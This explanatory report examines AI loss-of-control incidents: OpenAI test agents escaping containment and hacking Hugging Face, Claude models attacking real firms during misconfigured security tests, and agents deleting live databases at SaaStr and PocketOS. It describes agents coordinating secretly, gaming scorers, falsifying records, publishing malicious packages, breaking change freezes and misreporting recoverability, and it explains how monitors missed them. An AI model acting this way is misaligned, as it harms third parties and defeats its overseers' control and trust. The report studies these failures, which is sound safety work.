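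Apollo Research's threat map covers only those routes in which an AI system carries out the actions itself. Apollo assumes that the company uses the system for AI research, and that the system is highly capable, misaligned and inclined to scheme, which means taking covert action in pursuit of its own goals. Apollo doesn't assume that the system can take every step perfectly or without being detected.

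METR's evidence supports the first condition and much of the second. The third is harder to establish because an agent that was good at scheming would hide it. The agents METR studied deceived people to get through a difficult task, but none showed any sign of trying to shape its successor. Pistillo and colleagues say there is a "significant chance" that a company will eventually hand its research to a misaligned agent unknowingly, but they don't estimate how large.

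However, agents could cause some of the harm without scheming or having a long-term plan. If a company asks an agent to build a difficult safety test, the agent might fake a working result, as agents have already done when asked to write difficult programs. The company might then rely on a test that detects nothing. Agents also supply some of the reward signal that trains new models. If an agent judging a successor's work overlooked the shortcuts it takes itself, it could teach the successor to take them too.

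The agents' uneven abilities make this more likely. Improvements to the speed of training code are easy to check, and Claude has become very good at making them. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that when Claude was asked to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A safety assessment of the resulting model is much harder to check, and it requires the kind of judgement METR found agents lacked. A company can therefore use agents to build new systems faster well before it can trust agents to assess those systems.

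The risk would grow if agents also took over the decisions. An agent that set research priorities could favour designs that are harder to monitor, and one with authority over deployments could approve a misaligned successor itself, with no need for a rogue deployment. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, puts the chance that companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. He compares the people left in charge to directors of a company that consists entirely of AI systems, who depend on those systems to explain what the company is doing.

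## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

A few months earlier, METR had concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. OpenAI had started these agents itself and knew they were running, so this was not quite a rogue deployment, but it did not know what they were doing. Two reports published on 26 August explain most of what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, covers how the agents behaved during the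 attack. OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period, from the first signs in training to the shutdown of the models.

### Warning signs in training

The behaviour began on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get out through the package store, an internal service from which agents could install software. It failed but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from this improvised message board to get onto the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity.

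On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The run continued until 4 July, when the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI then revoked the agents' access, blocked the flaws they had used and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

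Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The decision in June is the hardest to defend, because the responders already knew about the message board. According to OpenAI, however, the leaders in charge of incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, even after the outage.

### How the attack developed

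OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to extract a hidden string of text. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in the new store and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files left by the end of 13 July.

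The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded from it that the automated scorer would also examine a record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to fool one.

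On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. Hundreds of other agents stopped working on their projects to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI, the agents had administrator-level control of several groups of servers less than 13 hours later. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

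The attack then slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. This did not happen because anyone had noticed the attack. By then, all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators had stopped. METR suspects that some outside process ended them but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

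Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's agents were also attacking OpenAI, which is how the company found out that they were behind the break-in. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In a separate run, agents based on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access there. An alert about this activity led staff to the evidence on 20 July. OpenAI might have found out soon anyway, because Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server.

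OpenAI stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July, it had halted all use and training of the research model that drove the attack. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family.

### What the agents achieved together

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on this research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Both models could find security flaws that nobody had reported before. But METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

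The clearest example concerns the scorer, whose workings an agent couldn't observe because the agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer. A message board let an agent that was about to finish arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. This didn't improve the agent's own score and risked spoiling it. Most attempts failed or revealed little, but one showed the others the start of the command that ran the scorer.

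Other experiments risked an agent's whole task. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left, or that expected to fail because they had already seen the answer by illegitimate means. One agent agreed to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have gone ahead after another agent argued that the information would "save hundreds".

The busiest coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that coordinator. The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, such as naming an owner for each one and letting others veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally posted as another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

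These rules worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Some overwrote each other's work, and others made confident but wrong predictions from very little data. The agents hadn't found a general way past the scorer by 13 July. METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped or distracted them.

The benefit of agents building on each other's work is easier to see in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found the login details and the first weakness, a second reproduced the method and shared it, and a third took control of the servers. A test of how well a single agent can hack would miss this kind of progress, and a test of a small group might miss it too.

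### What OpenAI granted and what the agents took

The agents began with much less access than they ended up with:

| Kind of access | What OpenAI granted | What the agents obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | An isolated environment for each agent, in some cases for several days | Control of machines at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and of a cloud customer's test server |
| Network | The package store, for installing software | The open internet |
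| Communication | None between separate agents | At least two message boards and several smaller channels |
| Authority | A limited login for the package store | Administrator rights at OpenAI and Hugging Face |

OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

The message board is a borderline case. The agents had no permission to talk to each other, but METR found that they could write to the store with the ordinary rights they needed to install software. They had the affordance without the permission, so only their own propensity could have stopped them. To get onto the internet, however, the agents had to break through a barrier that OpenAI had put there to block access.

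The human-led and AI-led routes to vulnerability combined in this attack. OpenAI connected tens of thousands of agents skilled at hacking to one shared service, and the agents created the rest of the vulnerability themselves. Apollo Research's advice to limit access still seems right, but the limits have to withstand the system they are meant to contain. After the outage, OpenAI closed the routes the agents had been using, but the agents found new ones within about two days of the test restarting.

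### Why impossible tasks led to an attack

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into using the intended flaw. They included these programs unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

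When an agent couldn't complete its task, it would search its environment for another way to pass. The package store was one of the few things it could reach, and it would find the message board there. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to reach the board.

Other agents would simply have failed the test. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke in, copied the original and was rewarded for it. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. It thinks the habit of working with other agents carried over to improvised channels. The trigger was therefore misalignment that had developed in training, and the impossible tasks brought it out.

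It is less clear how often models would behave this way in other settings. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers' versions have. This is reassuring for customers, but less so for a company that needs to test its models without those protections. The agents in July had also received a clear instruction to use only the intended flaw and a warning that they would fail otherwise. They cheated anyway, and the warning gave them a reason to hide it.

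### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents chose this target. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs, or perhaps parts of the scorer itself, on Hugging Face's servers.

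METR looked at the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' work. METR also assigned each agent one main motive, which was to understand the scorer for about 60 per cent and to get solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

These counts are only modest evidence because an AI model did the classifying, METR didn't have time to check it in detail, and the same file could serve either purpose. The stronger argument is that the agents already had the answers and had confirmed this well before the attack. Many were also sure that no legitimate solution to their task existed. OpenAI's explanation may fit the first searches of Hugging Face better than the attack itself.

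The incident is more worrying if the agents meant to deceive whoever checked their work than if they only wanted to steal answers. Once an agent has stolen an answer, it has no further use for the system it broke into. But an agent trying to deceive its checkers has a reason to learn how the checking is done and to interfere with it, and it could use the same skills against human overseers.

### How they decided whether to take part

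When the attack began, 533 agents had already been on the board for a few hours, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. METR found that such doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

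Some agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another realised that it could delete or restart some of Hugging Face's servers and decided not to, though it went on using stolen login details. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data. It asked the board for consent, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

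METR found that between three and six agents thought about alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, or saw no obvious way to do it. Others reported problems to the message board, as if it were in charge. One OpenAI researcher suggested that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions because they had been trained to collaborate.

The agents behaved only partly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Two thirds of the 100 agents that METR examined showed an interest in gaining generally useful infrastructure or login details. But some agents gave up their own runs to help the others, which is the opposite of self-preservation. Many of these agents already expected to fail, so they were often giving up little.

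This readiness to help also weakens Redwood Research's argument that score-seeking systems are safer because separate copies don't share a goal. In July, agents with different tasks worked together as though they shared a goal, and passed their work on to others when they were running out of time.

### Falsified records and gaps in the evidence

The agents also learned to falsify records of their actions. METR found at least 96 agents, about 7 per cent of those it studied, whose records did not match what they had done. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it can't rule out subtler ones. In their written reasoning, the agents nearly always said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and rarely mentioned deceiving people. They did mislead Hugging Face in a few places, for example by giving malicious changes innocent descriptions.

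OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found false entries in the records that OpenAI gave it, and guesses that a grader would have used the same records. Both could be right if OpenAI keeps separate logs, but neither report establishes whether it does.

METR found no agent that tried to disguise its reasoning. This supports METR's earlier view that written reasoning is a valuable safeguard. The agents described their plans openly, but OpenAI's monitoring did not alert anyone to them in time.

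OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR read date from 7 July or later. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, whether the agents would have done worse things, or the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that a brief review of this kind is not a root-cause investigation.

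METR's findings also depended heavily on the data it had. The first transcripts (records of agents' actions and reasoning) that OpenAI selected for METR covered only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. METR asked for more and returned twice, spending six days at OpenAI in all. It did not learn that agents had successfully falsified records until the third visit, when it had about 1,300 transcripts. METR estimates that these transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board. It could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

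METR had too much material to read itself, so it relied for most of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR noticed no lies from the model but isn't confident that it would have noticed any. These problems are a reason to trust the broad outline, which many messages and both companies' findings support, more than the exact percentages or the descriptions of motives.

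OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It removed details of how the research model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says nothing else important to its conclusions is missing. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report also omits information, including the exact prompt it gave the agents.

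### A warning or a failure of oversight

In September, the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identified three conditions that were present together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. These closely match the three in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the Panel. The incident therefore shows that events can follow the path described by this three-condition model, but not that other paths are less likely.

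In its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It says that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones, and it does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, goes much further in a personal assessment. She thinks the attack is more than halfway from the typical known case of cheating six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those earlier cases, a single agent might alter a test so that its program passed, whereas in July more than 1,000 agents worked on projects that outlasted any one of them. She expects that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company, which could then draw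 in newer models and gradually gain control of the company. She also says the attack might be the last clear warning, because later agents could be better at hiding what they do.

"More than halfway" is hard to assess because nobody has a way to measure the distance. The remaining steps may also be harder than those already taken. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and most of them were trying to pass a test. To take over a company, they would have to pursue a goal for months and deceive people who were actively looking for them. Still, some of what Cotra fears happened on a small scale. After the attack, later agents found the message board again and adopted the first group's methods, and on 19 July agents based on a different model used what the earlier ones had left behind.

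Others see mainly a failure by OpenAI. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the Panel of presenting corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and neglecting ordinary legal liability. The security company Recorded Future notes in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that the agents mostly used methods familiar from human hackers. Saxe, an expert quoted by Scientific American, calls the incident an inflection point for AI safety but thinks that better planning could have limited the breach.

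The attack would not have happened in July if OpenAI had stopped the run in June or kept the test away from shared services. The Panel largely accepts this, and says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But OpenAI's failure explains only how the agents had the opportunity to attack. A group of ordinary programs in the same badly secured environment would not have organised an attack. Better oversight would have contained the agents' behaviour, but it would not have removed the misalignment that caused it.

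OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. The attack's scale was unusual, but its main elements were not. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and such boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

### Where it falls on the scale of severity

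The incident was a Deviation under Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control, though far more serious than the Operator purchase. Nobody has published a total cost, but the known damage was modest. According to Recorded Future, Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or software, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure. Even if the incident cost $100 million in total, it would score 54 on Apollo's scale, below the 62 at which Bounded loss of control begins.

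The case for a higher placing is stronger if persistence counts separately. Agents misused OpenAI's systems on and off for more than two months, and they came back after the company had erased their first message board. But OpenAI could have ended the test at any time. When it finally decided to, it stopped the active runs quickly, and neither report describes agents resisting the shutdown. Most of the delay occurred because people didn't notice the problem or underestimated it.

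The incident falls outside the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. It fits the broader definitions of the European Commission and the UN Panel, because for almost two weeks in July, OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing and so could not reliably direct or constrain them.

A Deviation can still come close to becoming something worse. Forlini suggests that a similar attack on a bank or a hospital could have been more serious. Hugging Face also benefited from the agents' narrow aims and from the unexplained stop that removed the main coordinators while the attack was still spreading.

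## Claude's break-ins during misconfigured security tests

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems. Someone had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the Claude models didn't have to break through a barrier to get online, as OpenAI's agents had.

Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth on 9 September. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the first three as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had been misaligned. The events are therefore a good test of how well researchers can tell different kinds of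 triggers apart.

### The four incidents

In each case, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which means breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of information. The contractor Irregular had built the exercises. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which was false, and was not told which systems were off limits. Each model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, without the filters that normally block hacking.

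The earliest incident, in January, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own practice target, which made the task impossible. It realised this and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. In between, it reached the internet and got into a stranger's machine, where it collected login details, changed settings and read one person's personal information. At one point it suspected that some of the machines weren't part of the exercise, but it carried on.

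Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the website and its users were real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the website was reachable. It downloaded user records and private chats, deleted an account, and stopped only when the system no longer responded. Claude attacked this company in four runs.

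The third model was an unreleased Anthropic research model. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model then tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed to arrive too fast, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one company's system, where it downloaded files and installed a program for controlling the system remotely. Much later it recognised the company's name and stopped.

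Anthropic worries most about Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to hack a fictional company, and it planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but decided that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It then spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package less than an hour after it appeared, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One of them leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used these to get into the firm's live database.

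On Apollo Research's scale, these incidents would all be Deviations. They were easy to stop but not easy to notice. Anthropic didn't discover the January break-in until August, and the two victims it had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't detected anything.

### Similar incidents at Meta, Google and a UK government institute

Irregular also tests models for Anthropic's competitors. In August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal systems. Irregular said the cause was exactly the same problem Anthropic had disclosed.

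Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May during another misconfigured Irregular test, reportedly without retrieving any information, according to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Google confirmed this only in September, after a newspaper reported it. Three rival developers had relied on Irregular to isolate their tests, so its mistakes affected all three.

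The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident in late July, because it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. If no run involved both models, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

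In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert.

### The case for operator error

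The argument for blaming the people who ran Anthropic's tests is that none of the four break-ins would have happened if they had sealed the environment. They also told the models something false and set no limits on where to search. They left the model with a target it could no longer reach in at least two cases, and one model tried to stop but couldn't.

If this diagnosis is right, the remedy is to design better tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to confirm that each task is solvable, and to monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This small change is sensible because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The claim that the model has no access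 would then be false, which would give the model a reason to doubt that what it sees is real.

In Apollo Research's model, however, operator error of this kind isn't a trigger, because it explains how the models got access but not what they did with it. It also differs from the usual human-led route to vulnerability, because nobody chose to grant the access. Advice to restrict access won't help a company that is wrong about what access its system already has, so someone has to test the limits as well as set them.

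AISI's incident is the best evidence that operator error doesn't fully explain the break-ins. AISI had opened the connection on purpose and hadn't told the models it was closed, but Mythos 5 still attacked strangers. Some of AISI's prompts did wrongly imply that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### The case for malfunction

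Another possibility is that the models had no improper goal and were mistaken. They pursued only the exercise. Mistaking a real company for a simulated one would then be like misreading a sensor, which Apollo would call a pure malfunction.

This fits the research model fairly well. Anthropic's researchers replayed its run from the point where it had recognised the real company, and inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. The model backed off every time. In another set of replays, they told it that it could quit without penalty if its environment had failed, and it always quit soon after its target shut down. Accurate information and a working way to stop would remedy a malfunction like this. The early Opus 4.6 had neither, and might also have behaved well with both.

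But the mistakes systematically favoured continuing the task. Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had seen separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the system as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. The research model had labelled 31 per cent of its evidence as real while it was deliberating, compared with 66 per cent for fresh copies.

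A false belief about the internet can't explain Opus 4.7's behaviour either, because it had identified the company as real. Its mistake was about permission, which it barely checked. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time, but it always acknowledged that nobody had given it authorisation when they asked who had. In replays, it went ahead almost as often with further evidence that the business was real (67 per cent) as without it (69 per cent). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases it only read from the system.

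### The case for misalignment

Anthropic identified two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

The evidence is clearest for Mythos 5. Researchers replayed the moment before it committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays, the same as before. If it had been acting on a false belief that the target was not real, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet always made it abandon its original route.

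In one exchange, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it replied that 5 had been a lazy hedge and the true figure was 1 or 2 per cent at most. When researchers challenged it like this after it had acknowledged some chance of harm, it took back what it had said 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent of the time.

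The charge of recklessness therefore doesn't depend on what the model really believed. A demolition crew that sees a 5 per cent chance that people are inside a building can't excuse itself by saying the building was probably empty. Anthropic couldn't establish whether Mythos 5 was sincere. Readings of the model's internal activity gave some sign of unspoken doubts, but Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

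Recklessness is hard to place in Apollo's division, because the model was pursuing the goal its developer had assigned. It counts as misalignment only if the intended goal includes limits, such as not harming strangers. That seems the right reading, since no developer wants a model to capture a flag regardless of the harm it does. But misalignment then covers systems that give too little weight to other people as well as systems with aims of their own. Systems with their own aims have a reason to seek lasting power and resist correction. These models had no such reason, and two of the four stopped or tried to stop.

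Anthropic's records suggest that training can reduce recklessness to some extent. While developing Mythos 5, the company trained one version with some tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. Staff found the version without these tasks more usable, and Anthropic released it despite slightly worse results on alignment tests. The company now calls dropping the tasks a mistake. A later version trained on more of them scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

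Anthropic found no single root cause. A suspected cause is that models practise on so many mock websites that they tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In training, that assumption was correct, and reckless actions based on it did no harm.

Newer models still have the problem. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic presents this as an improvement. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.7, the older model that attacked a real company, which did something severely harmful in 22 per cent of simulated runs. The tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models went ahead only after correctly saying that the environment was fake.

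Training and containment also have to make up for each other's failures. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. A prompt instruction therefore can't replace a sealed network during a run of nearly 2,000 actions.

### Anthropic's judgement of its own models

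In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that Claude tried to conceal its actions, worked with other agents, or had goals beyond the task. AISI saw both disguise and cooperation between agents in its own tests, mostly from Mythos 5, so Anthropic's finding describes Claude's behavior only in these four incidents.

A model can also mislead a monitor without hiding anything. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed. Access to a model's reasoning can therefore make a monitor less effective when the model has convinced itself of something false.

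Anthropic has an obvious interest in the conclusions, but the September assessment is harsher than the July one and corrects a point that had favoured the company. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, the research model, had stopped by itself. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of having stopped after about 120 actions. If the chances weren't independent, Anthropic says, the model might have continued indefinitely.

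Some of Anthropic's conclusions are still hard for outsiders to check. The company relied heavily on AI models to classify the results and examined the January incident in less depth. It has published the full record of the Mythos 5 run, but in July it said it couldn't yet release the other records without exposing the victims. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records outside the period of the break-ins. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews.

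## Failures without a conflicting goal: the Replit database deletion

False beliefs caused Claude models to misbehave in their security tests, but Anthropic still judged the models misaligned because they favoured whichever belief let them continue. A pure malfunction involves no such bias towards a goal. Stix and colleagues expect malfunctions to remain even if researchers solve alignment, so it matters how much harm a malfunction alone could cause.

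Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, its AI agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, although SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to change nothing. The incident is a well-known possible example of a failure without a conflicting goal.

### What the agent did

Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with the agent. The app's database held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. According to SaaStr, the agent could reach these records directly because the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. A Replit spokesperson quoted in The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) said that developers could already separate the two but had to set this up themselves.

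The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports Lemkin's complaint that, before the deletion, the agent had been hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports and had misreported a test result. He had declared a freeze on changes, and a file of standing instructions told the agent to show him every proposed change and wait for permission. SaaStr counts eleven further warnings in capital letters.

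The agent then saw output suggesting that the database was empty. Without asking, it ran a command that developers normally use to match a database's structure to their code, which deleted the live records. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the records back, because it had destroyed every version and Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described rollbacks as reversing database changes. A day later, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

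Replit responded by separating development and live databases automatically. It also gave the agent access to the company's documentation and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Whether it was a malfunction

The public record consists mostly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and the agent's explanation is unreliable. The agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", according to Fortune (2025), but the project was nine days old. It seems to have produced the kind of apology people write after a disaster, so its claim to have panicked is weak evidence of why it acted.

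The false statement about the rollback looks most like a malfunction. Lemkin called it a lie, but SFist (2025) reports that Replit attributed it to hallucination, in which a model confidently states something untrue. Replit's explanation fits better, because the agent had already admitted the deletion and the false statement made its mistake look worse. An agent trying to escape blame would have mentioned the rollback.

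The deletion itself is harder to classify. The agent may have misjudged the state of the database, much as the electricity company's agent might misread a sensor. But Lemkin's instruction applied whether or not the database was empty, so this mistake can't fully explain why the agent acted. It may have lost track of the instruction, which would be a malfunction. Or it may have prioritized getting the app to work over following the instruction, which would be closer to the recklessness that Anthropic found in Claude. Anthropic could test such explanations by replaying its models' runs with different information, but nobody has published a similar test for Replit's agent.

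The fake data and reports look more like misalignment, because they made unfinished work appear finished. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the whole case as unintentional. That label is probably right for the deletion, but the agent's earlier behaviour suggests that it had problems beyond occasional faults.

### A deletion in nine seconds

A better-documented case followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details didn't match. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

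To do this, it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent then erased the live database in nine seconds with a single command. It later wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

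The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the missing data.

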